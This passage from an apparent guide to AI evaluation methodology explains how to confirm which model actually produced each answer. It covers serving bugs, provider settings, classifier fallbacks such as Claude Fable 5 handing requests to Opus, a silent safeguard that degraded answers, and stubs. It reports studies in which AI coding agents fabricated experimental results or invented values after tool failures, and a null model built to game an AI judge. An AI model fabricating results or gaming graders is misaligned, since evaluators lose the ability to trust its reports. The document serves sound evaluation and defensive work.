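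People can also mistake a bug for an effect of low precision. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang and studied the 70 that developers had closed. They attributed 19.4% to numerical precision alone. The rest came from the serving framework (30.6%), the code for a particular model, including its settings and chat template (25.5%), and the low-level routines that run on the graphics card (24.5%). The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with answers that still looked reasonable.

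In one case, Google's Gemma 3 lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, because the serving software vLLM misapplied the mechanism that limits how much of the preceding text some layers can use. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. When asked for the total of a sandwich order, the model on the faulty server correctly calculated $15 for the subs, $3 for crisps and $2 for biscuits, but then added them up as 15 + 15 + 15. It answered $100, when the correct total with fees was $29. Someone who read only that transcript could easily conclude that Gemma 3 is bad at arithmetic.

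Gu and colleagues separate rounding from bugs by looking inside the network. They run a trusted implementation at both low and full precision, run the suspect server at low precision, and compute for each component

R = (suspect's distance from the full-precision values) ÷ (trusted low-precision run's distance from the same values)

If rounding alone puts the trusted run 0.02 away and the suspect is 0.021 away, R is about 1 and there is nothing to fix. If the suspect is 0.6 away, R is 30. The bug is probably in the first component after which R stays high. The automated version found the right cause on its first attempt in 80% of test cases, at about $30 a case. It needs a correct implementation to compare with, which may not exist in the first days after a model's release.

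### Names, defaults and limits on hosted models

The provider loads a hosted model, so the evaluator chooses only what to put in the request. If an alias moves to a new checkpoint on the second day of a four-day run, the final score is an average over two models. On a self-run server, one command can change the model behind a name. vLLM has an option that replaces an adapter's weights but keeps its name, intended for training runs that update the adapter continually. A dated name helps only if the operator keeps the snapshot fixed.

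Evaluators can also simply run the wrong model when two models have similar names. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe doing this while preparing a safety evaluation of another model, Kimi K2.5. They meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Thinking, but ran it on the much more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro and spent $6,000. In a footnote, they attribute the mistake to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that was helping them.

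The evaluators noticed that the scores were unexpectedly high. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, which scored 78.3%. They looked for published results to confirm this but found that OpenAI had issued no system card for the Pro version. They mention both the bill and the scores but don't say which first revealed the mistake.

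The provider served the model named in the request, so testing the provider's honesty would not have caught the error. Running twenty questions first and checking the cost against the budget probably would have. Mahajan and the co-author later added that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software, which one commenter described as producing several lines of reasoning and picking the best. If so, they tested the intended weights as part of a different system.

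A provider can serve a model under the right name but with the wrong settings. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort through a range of providers on AIME 2025, 32 times each. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the median score was 93.3% at six providers and 80.0% at Microsoft Azure. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting and treated every request as medium effort. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's median rose to 93.3%. CompactifAI, which had the lowest score at 36.7%, sells heavily compressed models, so it was probably serving altered weights.

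Harness defaults may also conflict with a model's requirements. Epoch AI notes that the LM Evaluation Harness sets the temperature to 0 by default for models it reaches through an API, while Moonshot AI requires 1.0 for Kimi's thinking mode.

Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and an output limit can cut them off first. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and it dropped providers with lower limits. Some other providers cut answers off below their advertised limit, even when the request allowed more tokens. A few returned empty or incomplete answers without reaching any limit, and some requests ran past the ten-minute timeout. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, so these failures remove points on the questions where a strong model would stand out.

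Epoch AI found that the choice of provider affected scores more than any other choice in accessing a model. Providers also handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators want to test a model in its first week, when providers are most likely to be running it badly. They can check a provider's results against the developer's own service, but Epoch AI points out that this service often gives weaker guarantees about data security, which is a serious drawback for a private test.

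### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

The broadest published comparison of hosts is Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), with measurements from October 8 to November 4, 2026. It covers 103 endpoints that serve six open-weight models. Each endpoint takes three tests:

- 500 tool-calling tasks, run 3 times
- 250 hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run 10 times
- 25 questions on long documents, run 25 times

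Artificial Analysis runs the same three tests on each endpoint and on its own copy of the model, the *reference deployment*. It divides each of the endpoint's scores by the reference's score on that test and averages the three percentages to get an index, where 100 means a match. For example, one endpoint for Muse Spark Open scored 49.9% on tool calling against the reference's 59.1%, or 84.4% of the reference. If it had matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be 94.8.

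The references use the official weights at the developer's recommended precision. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the hardware, serving software, precision and parsers for each. The references need as much care as any endpoint, since the one for Muse Spark Open required a fix to its tool-call parser. The methodology doesn't specify which revision of the weights was used for three of the six models, so someone repeating the work could download a repository that has since changed.

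Of the 103 endpoints, 24 scored below the reference, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval lay under 100. If every endpoint matched its reference, each would still have a 2.5% chance of scoring below it, so about two or three would do so by chance (103 × 0.025 ≈ 2.6). The errors are also linked, because all endpoints for one model share a reference, and an unusually high reference score makes all of them look worse. Still, chance is a poor explanation for 24, especially as Artificial Analysis could see what had gone wrong at most of them.

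The faults were spread unevenly across models. All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were in line with the reference, while 10 of the 26 for GLM-5.3 were below it, one of them at 67.2. Artificial Analysis sorts the causes into four groups.

| Cause | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output caps | The answer is cut off while the model is still reasoning | With a cap of 16,384 tokens, GLM-5.3 scored 7.6% on the academic questions, against 63.6% for the reference |
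| Less reasoning | The endpoint produces fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested setting | Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints used about 30% fewer and scored 48.4% and 48.6%, against 55.4% |
| Tool-call handling | The endpoint changes, drops or misformats the details of a call | Two Muse Spark Open endpoints turned text such as booking IDs into numbers |
| Request limits and broken streams | The connection closes before the model finishes | The longest reasoning answers go missing |

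None of these requires different weights, and most leave traces an evaluator can count. When it launched the index in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the lowest-scoring endpoints produced about half as many output tokens as the reference.

Low precision did less harm than commonly assumed. All three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints with 4-bit weights were in line with an 8-bit reference, at 97.2 to 104.2. A 4-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open was also in line with its 16-bit reference, and Artificial Analysis reports that 4-bit versions of GLM-5.3 held up too. An evaluator who learns that a host uses 4-bit weights should record it, but has more reason to worry about the output cap.

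An endpoint that passes may still differ from the intended system. The average margin of error is around 4 points, so the index will usually miss a true loss of 2 or 3 points. Its tests use the highest reasoning mode and the longest output that each endpoint supports, so someone who relies on default settings can get worse results than the index shows. The index also measures only accuracy, so an endpoint with an extra safety filter could match the reference on all three tests and still refuse dangerous requests far more often.

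### Checks before the run

Moonshot AI has developed a set of checks for anyone who hosts or rents its Kimi model. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to tell. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6. Users had been reporting odd benchmark scores, and the company traced a significant share of them to wrong sampling settings. The verifier therefore starts by checking whether the endpoint enforces the right values for settings such as temperature, and it runs the remaining checks only if the endpoint passes.

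The later checks test for particular faults. OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all. MMMU Pro tests image processing on more varied material. AIME 2025 requires very long answers, which expose memory bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot AI's own service scores 98.4% on it, averaged over 32 runs with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. The last two checks are a tool-calling test and SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks. Moonshot AI has not released its version of SWE-Bench. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each.

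EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the tool-calling test for an open evaluation toolkit, sends 2,000 stored conversations to an endpoint and checks whether it calls a tool in the same ones as Moonshot AI's official service did. It measures agreement with the F1 score, which is twice the number of conversations where both call a tool, divided by the sum of the numbers where each does. If the official service calls a tool in 600 conversations, the endpoint in 500, and both in 450, F1 is 900 ÷ 1,100, or 0.82. The rough pass mark is 0.73, well below 1, presumably because a model that samples its answers won't always make the same choice twice.

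F1 measures only whether the model calls tools at the right moments, so the test also reports how many calls have a valid format. Both numbers are necessary. In the Kimi K2 case, the repaired vLLM server reached an F1 of 0.84, above the pass mark Moonshot AI later set for K2 Thinking, but 24% of its calls were invalid.

For a model without such a kit, an evaluator can assemble a smaller one. Most of the checks below need only a few dozen requests. They work best in roughly this order, because measuring the output limit is useless if the checkpoint is wrong.

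| Fault | Symptom | Check before the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong checkpoint or revision | Often none, or a score far from the published one | Compare the hash of the loaded files with the specification |
| Confusion of similar names | Unexpected cost, speed or score | Copy the identifier from the specification, run twenty questions and compare the cost with the budget |
| Alias that moves | Scores shift between the first and last batches | Use a dated name, and repeat a few early questions at the end |
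| Layer missing from the checkpoint | A warning at loading; answers change after a restart | Read the loading log, then load twice and compare log-probabilities |
| Adapter not applied | Answers identical to the base model's | Compare log-probabilities with and without the adapter |
| Adapter made for another base | Answers differ from the base model's but are worse | Match the exact base version named in the adapter's files |
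| Wrong chat template | The model continues the user's text, or stray code appears in the prompt | Read the full token sequence for one long conversation that includes a tool call |
| Unintended precision | Small losses, mostly on long answers | Read the precision from the running server and try a few long mathematics problems |
| Reasoning setting ignored | Low and high effort use about the same number of tokens | Run twenty questions at each setting and compare the token counts |
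| Output cap | Empty or broken-off answers, many of the same length | Send questions that need very long answers and look at how each one ends |
| Timeouts or broken streams | Missing answers, mainly to the hardest questions | Time the longest answers and count failures separately from wrong answers |
| Faulty tool-call parser | Calls arrive as plain text or with the wrong data types | Check a sample of calls against the tools' declared formats |

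## Detecting when another model answers part of the test

An endpoint can pass every check before the run and still send some of the test questions to a different model. Some providers screen a request's content before deciding which model receives it, so testing the endpoint with twenty arithmetic questions won't show which model will answer a question about viruses.

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was not publicly available. Anthropic added classifiers to flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation*, here meaning attempts to extract the model's reasoning, for example to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 could answer it instead. An evaluator who sent a whole science exam to "claude-fable-5"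 could therefore get answers from both models.

### What a fallback looks like

In Anthropic's apps, automatic switching is on by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. A tester who pastes forty questions into one chat and overlooks the notice at question 12 gets Opus answers from then on. The classifiers that trigger switches also screen files, search results and stored memory, so a web page the model opens can cause a switch even if the question was harmless.

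When a classifier flags a request on the API, the customer gets a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply has the standard HTTP success code, 200, and a "stop_reason" field set to "refusal". If the classifier stops the request before the model writes anything, the text is empty. A monitor that counts errors misses the refusal, and a harness that reads only the text marks the empty answer wrong.

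When a fallback is set up, the reply contains three pieces of evidence about which model answered. The *served-model field*, labelled "model", names the model that produced the answer. A *fallback event*, a small block inside the answer, marks where one model took over from another and records the topic that triggered the switch. The billing record lists every attempt and the model that made it.

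The fallback event is the easiest of these to find, but some replaced answers don't have one. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic sends later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which it calls *sticky routing*. No classifier has declined those later turns, so they contain no fallback event. If the switch happens at the third turn of a ten-turn task, a script that counts fallback events finds one replaced answer and misses up to seven.

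When a reply is streamed, it arrives in pieces, and the first piece contains the name of the model that started the answer. If a classifier interrupts that model partway through, the fallback model finishes the text. A harness that took the name from the first piece then logs the wrong model for the part the fallback model wrote.

| Situation | What happens to a flagged request | Where the evidence is |
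|---|---|---|
| App, default setting | Opus answers, and stays selected | Notice, label on the answer, model picker |
| App, switching turned off | The conversation pauses | The pause itself |
| API, no fallback set | Refusal, often with no text | "stop_reason" |
| API, fallback set | Another model answers | Served-model field, fallback event, billing record |
| API, later turn after a fallback | The request goes straight to the fallback model | Served-model field and billing record |
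| API, streaming, flagged halfway | Two models write one answer | Fallback event and the billing record at the end |
| API, batch of stored requests | Refusal inside an item marked "succeeded"; no automatic fallback | "stop_reason" |

Coding agents also keep their own logs, which can show when another model has taken over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in Anthropic's agent program Claude Code, the switch was visible only in the log, not in the answers. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had worked on.

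UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's evaluation harness, now automatically records which model was requested and which one responded for each answer, and counts the fallbacks for each test item. The count includes calls made by the scorer, so if a Claude model grades the answers, a counted fallback may have affected the grader instead of the model under test. Without a fallback, Inspect by default scores a refused item like any other, so it typically gets zero, the same as a real failure. An option treats refusals as errors instead.

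Whether another model answers can also depend on the platform. Inspect's fallback setting works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, Inspect prints a warning and ignores the setting, so the same command can produce Opus answers on one platform and refusals on another. Anthropic's example API reply includes the topic that triggered a successful fallback, but UK AISI's guide describes the topic as missing. One of the two may be out of date, and an evaluator who keeps the raw replies can check.

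### The hidden safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that left no such evidence. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, quotes the section of the system card that disclosed it. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by editing the prompt, adding *steering vectors* (numbers that shift a model's internal state in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic would not notify users. Its launch post listed only the three visible safeguards.

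Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the share could be far higher in a benchmark of AI research tasks, which could consist almost entirely of requests in the targeted category. The served-model field would not have helped an evaluator detect that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the system, because no other model took over and the field would still have shown the correct name.

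The essay suggests a reason for the secrecy. People who search for jailbreaks automatically send many variants of a prompt and keep those that get through. A visible refusal shows them which variants failed, while a slightly worse answer gives them much less information. But honest users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, and safety researchers whose work resembles frontier development could not tell whether the safeguard affected them. The essay also raises, but does not answer, the question of why Anthropic did not use secrecy for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous, if secrecy protects better.

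On June 11, after two days of protest, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. According to the changelog of its revised system card, the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Commenters on the essay noted that the new version produced more false alarms. One of them, who had been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, wrote that the work was good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to rely on reading the answers to detect a substitute model.

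### Fallbacks now

Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all pass some flagged requests to a fallback model. Requests about biology, chemistry and frontier model development currently go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get a refusal with no fallback. API customers can accept Anthropic's choice of fallback model or choose up to three from a permitted list.

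Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now have fallbacks too. Opus 5.5 and the Fable models both send flagged biology requests to Opus 5, so a biology comparison between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 may compare Opus 5 with itself on some questions.

The share of flagged requests also depends on who runs the test, when, and on which platform. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own services on August 6, 2026, with the other cloud platforms to follow. For the Opus models, it also considers "account trust signals", and it gives some verified organizations fewer restrictions. Two evaluators can therefore send the same questions to the same model name on the same day and get answers from different mixtures of models. The specification should include the platform, the date and any special status of the account.

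### How four evaluators handled Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release with fallback to Opus 4.8 enabled, and published a single score that included both models' answers. Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests, with 64.9. Opus 4.8 answered in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had reported that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure describes ordinary use, and exams contain more science than most chats.

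Falling back to Opus 4.8 on some tasks probably had little effect on the overall ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallbacks on 9% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, the blended score is only 0.9 points too low. Artificial Analysis also labelled the tested system as Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 as fallback model", so readers could tell which system the score was for.

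Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, also turned the fallback on because it met so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity. Its report *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks as the most affected, including GPQA. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score was 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals this way moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th, but lowered its score on the overall Vals Index by only about 0.2 points.

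If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, we can use them to estimate roughly how many questions Opus 4.8 answered. It must have answered at least 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62% of the questions, because it got that many right. It can have answered at most 100 − 55.56 = 44.44%, because Fable 5 got the rest right itself. So about two in five questions went to Opus 4.8, which is about five times the average rate that Artificial Analysis found across its index.

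*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as preparing a financial workbook or a design file. The paper reports pass rates of 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, 22.0% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The row for Fable 5 in the results table has no note about fallbacks. On a public set of 152 tasks, the two-point gap between the leaders is about three tasks, too few to settle which is better.

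The Batch's article gives a breakdown, but its numbers don't fit together. It has Fable 5 refusing about 35% of tasks, with a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks it did alone and 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over or finished. The weighted average would then be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%

and not 22.0%. To get 22.0%, Opus 4.8 would have to have been involved in only about 15% of the tasks. The 35% may count something other than whole tasks, or repeated runs may have changed the weights. The 22.0% is the safer figure to cite, since Sun and colleagues report it themselves.

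ARC Prize's abstract puzzles give a biology or cybersecurity classifier little to flag, but ARC Prize still declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to keep nothing, because its test questions have to stay private. By November 9, 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores for Fable 5.2, including 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

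### A score for the model or for the service

Measuring what a model can do, or what a thief could do with its weights, requires answers from that model alone. A Fable 5 score that includes Opus 4.8's answers partly reflects Opus 4.8's knowledge, and it goes out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

Customers can't buy Fable 5 without its classifiers. A company choosing a model for a biology help desk should care that Opus 5 will write many of the answers. Testing Fable 5 without them would overstate how good the company's answers will be.

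"The service" also varies, because the app and the API have different defaults. In the app, Opus answers flagged questions, and the 93.18% on GPQA Diamond roughly measures that setup. A developer who calls the API without setting a fallback gets a refusal instead, so the 55.56% is closer to that developer's experience. Neither score is wrong, but the 55.56% is a poor measure of ability, because Fable 5 must have correctly answered at least 89% of the questions it handled itself.

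Outside evaluators usually can't measure the model alone. They had no access to Mythos 5, so they could only look at the questions that the classifiers let through, and those may be easier or harder than the rest. Vals AI's results for the next version show how much this matters. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with and without credit for fallback-assisted tasks. On SRE Bench (the initials usually stand for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. Three quite different scores follow from that one run:

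| How flagged tasks count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for fallback-assisted tasks | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Fallback-assisted tasks count as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Fallback-assisted tasks left out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

Vals AI published the first two scores, and the third is calculated from its counts. The pass rate was 16.4% (32 of 195) on assisted tasks and 41.8% on the others. The fallback models may be worse at this work, or the flagged tasks may be harder, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The 41.8% is therefore not an estimate of what Fable 5.1 would score on the whole test without classifiers. To compare that figure with another model's score, an evaluator would have to score the other model on the same 67 tasks.

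Fallbacks also blur the line between testing a model and testing a product. Vals AI's *Methodology* distinguishes tests of models, agents and products, and Vals AI runs models through a fixed harness so that differences in scores reflect the model. A score with fallback turned on is partly a product score, even though it appears on the same leaderboard as scores for single models.

Publishing both scores and the number of fallback-assisted tasks, as Vals AI did for Fable 5.1, seems to be the best practice so far. It requires nothing extra once the logs exist, and it lets readers with different questions use the same run.

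### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

Fable 5 users could expect a notice for most switches, but a few months earlier, a subscriber to OpenAI's coding service discovered a switch only by checking the logs. In the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the user says they had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of February 12 when, in the afternoon, it became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the record of a completed reply listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", an older model.

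This is one user's log, and the quoted part omits the name of the requested model, so readers have to take the user's word for which model was requested. The served-model field is still much stronger evidence than the impression of slowness that prompted the search. The cause is less certain, but the user later wrote that the rerouting had returned even after they were verified on OpenAI's page for cybersecurity work, which suggests a cybersecurity safeguard.

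A harness would have caught the change if it had compared the requested model name with the name returned in each reply and stopped at the first mismatch. The comparison has to allow for aliases, because a request for an alias normally returns a dated name. It also works only if the provider reports the name honestly and no reseller rewrites it.

### How many answers to check

If the field is reliable, the evaluator can read it for every answer. The evaluator needs to sample only when the field is missing or suspect and each check takes real work, such as examining an answer for signs of another model.

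Suppose a provider reroutes a share q of the requests at random. The evaluator picks n answers at random and checks each with a method that always recognizes the substitute. One check misses the rerouting with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If another model gives 8% of the answers (q = 8%), the rate that Artificial Analysis found, the chance that 50 checks (n = 50) all miss it is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. Rarer substitutions take far more checks to find.

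| Share rerouted | Chance that 50 checks miss it | Checks needed to get that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.5% | 36 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.03% | 98.5% | about 10,000 |

The last row uses Anthropic's traffic estimate for the hidden safeguard. Even 10,000 checks would help there only if the method could recognize a weakened Fable 5. Imperfect recognition also makes a miss more likely at higher rates. If the method recognizes the substitute only half the time, the chance that fifty checks miss an 8% share rises from 1.5% to about 13% (0.96⁵⁰).

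When rerouting depends on the topic, using the overall share in the formula can understate the chance of missing it. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of them about biology, and the provider reroutes 80 of the biology questions and nothing else. The overall share is again 8%, and fifty questions drawn at random from the test will still usually include a rerouted one. But many evaluators instead send a standard set of probes, such as arithmetic and short coding tasks. The provider reroutes none of these, so q for the probes is zero and the chance of missing the problem is 100%, however many the evaluator sends.

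Even a proper random sample can mislead when the substituted answers are concentrated in one subject. Another model wrote 80% of the answers behind the biology score, but a random sample of fifty answers from the whole test would include only about four substitutes, and reporting this as "8% contamination" would make the problem seem tolerable.

Checking each topic separately fixes both problems. In the invented test, three random checks of biology questions would have only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of all missing the rerouting. The evaluator should run most of the checks on topics that a safety classifier might flag, and report a rate for each topic.

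Real classifiers affect tests about as unevenly as the invented one does. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with more safeguards, the company Mercor repeated its tests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the score for diagnosing faults from monitoring data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for integration tasks fell by only 2 points. On Mercor's separate test of agent work, the re-released model solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before, so someone who repeated only that test would have concluded that nothing had changed.

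The topic of the opening question alone may not trigger the classifier. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* covers biology data analysis and reports that most refusals on several benchmarks came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a file in a common format for biological data. A short biology question would probably not reproduce that, so the checks should use complete tasks from the test, with their data files.

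An evaluator should also spread checks across the whole run and draw them from different conversations. The GPT-5.3-Codex user noticed nothing wrong until the afternoon, so fifty checks in the morning might all have passed. Sticky routing makes substitutions cluster, because one flagged turn can divert the rest of a conversation. Fifty turns from five conversations are therefore closer to five independent checks than to fifty.

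## Ruling out stubs and cached answers

The checks for rerouting assume that some model wrote each answer during the run. That may be false if the answer came from a stub, which is a few lines of placeholder code, or from a cache of answers a model wrote earlier. Stubs and caches are easier to rule out than a substitute model, because a live model can do things that a fixed or stored reply can't, such as add two numbers chosen a second ago. Ordinary test questions rarely require this, so the evaluator has to add such a check.

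### How a stub survives into a real run

Programmers call a stand-in for a real component a *test double*. A test double is usually left in place because it is connected through a setting that nobody checks again. *Response Cache*, part of the documentation for lmms-eval, a harness for multimodal models, includes an example command that requests a model called "grok-2-latest" from port 8000 on the evaluator's own machine. The address is set in an environment variable, which also applies to later commands in the same terminal session. If a test double is running on that port, its answers are recorded in the results under the name grok-2-latest.

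A stub can also replace the model on individual questions. A program's *error handler* is the code that runs when an operation fails. It can stop the run or record a failure, but if it returns a default value, the harness has supplied the answer instead of the model. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that saves data and returns the status "ok". If saving fails, its error handler logs a warning but still returns "ok". An evaluation has the same problem if its error handler returns an empty string when the model's server times out.

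Parris suspects that AI coding tools write such handlers more often than people do, because their training penalizes a crash more than a wrong result. A rule-based scanner found 0.435 serious problems of this general kind per file in 955 files attributed to AI, compared with 0.242 in 955 files by human programmers. The files came from different projects, so this is evidence of a difference but not of its cause. When a language model looked for the same problems, it reported about one for every 44 that the scanner found. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook the fault, though the scanner may also flag too much. Either way, an evaluator should not rely on an AI review of the harness. Disconnecting the model and checking the score is quicker and more reliable.

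When an AI agent runs the experiment, it can invent the results. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, gave ten machine-learning research tasks to the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. In one case, the logs show that the experiment failed to run and the agent substituted simulated numbers. Explicit instructions not to fabricate results did not stop this. Human reviewers caught some cases from implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should score about 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs caught more.

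*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with a planned fault in a file, database or other tool. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was highest, at 38%, when the tool returned damaged or partial data that looked complete. One agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents invented an answer in 15% of runs and reported the failure in 78%.

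*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) found a sharper divide with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a tool's reply carried the status "error", the model gave no dishonest answers. When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers were dishonest, meaning that the model stated a value anyway or made up a reason for withholding it. When an agent runs the evaluation, an error handler that reports "ok" therefore both hides the failure from the evaluator and makes the agent more likely to invent a result.

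The models in these two studies were not the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to the agents a leading lab would use, but the remedies take little enough effort to use anyway. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues used a second program to check in code whether the values in an agent's answer appeared in any tool output. Together with step-by-step supervision by a stronger model, this cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. For an evaluation that an agent has run, the equivalent check is to recompute the final score from the saved answers.

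No published safety evaluation is known to have tested a stub by mistake. The closest case is Kalei AI's leaderboard, where the placeholder was in the scorer. The absence of cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because a stub can get an excellent safety score and people seldom investigate good results.

### Scoring that rewards silence

Some tasks have "do nothing" as the right answer, so a stub passes them. τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can serve airline and retail customers, includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and decline. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The empty agent passed only 6% of the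 retail tasks, so evaluators need to measure the score for doing nothing separately for each part of a benchmark.

The problem was already visible in *WorkBench* (2024), a test of office tasks in which 122 of the 690 tasks require no action. If the grader checks only the final state of the calendar, mailbox and other records, an agent that does nothing scores 17.7%. One real agent scored 16% overall, with 77% on the tasks that required no action and 2% on the rest.

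Graders that compare the quality of answers can also reward a fixed reply. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) introduced "null models", which give the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, a null model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers had designed the reply to fool the judge, so an ordinary stub that returns "test" would do much worse. The result is better evidence about cheating than about accidents, but it shows that a high score from an AI judge doesn't prove that the answers responded to the questions.

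Newer tests of honesty can have the same gap. Kaynar and colleagues count a run with no answer as an honest failure, so a silent stub would have a fabrication rate of 0%, better than the best agent's 5.5%. Sethi and colleagues also include silent runs in their total, reasoning that a run without an answer can't contain a fabrication. Both choices are reasonable for studying fabrication in models that are known to be running. Kaynar and colleagues also report how often agents recovered and got the right answer, a measure on which a stub would score close to 0%. Tests of harm or dishonesty need to be paired with a measure like this, which a system can pass only by doing something useful.

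### A stub with a perfect safety score

For example, suppose a safety test is meant to send 300 harmful requests to Corvid 3, the fictional model from earlier. A grader marks an answer unsafe if it contains usable help. The real Corvid 3 would give such help 60 times, an unsafe rate of 20%. But during setup, an engineer connected a stub that returns an empty string, and nobody removed it.

If a stub returns 300 empty strings, the grader finds no usable help in them, so the unsafe rate is 0%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in 300 independent tries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the unsafe rate is below about 1%. That bound is correct for the stub but doesn't apply to the model the evaluator meant to test.

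Adding 100 harmless requests on similar subjects exposes the problem.

| Source of the answers | Harmful requests answered (of 300) | Harmless requests answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Corvid 3 | 60 | 96 |
| Stub that returns nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Stub that returns a fixed refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Corvid 3, with half of its long answers lost to timeouts | 30 | 48 |

An extremely cautious model could also answer nothing, so two zeros are a reason to investigate rather than proof of a stub.

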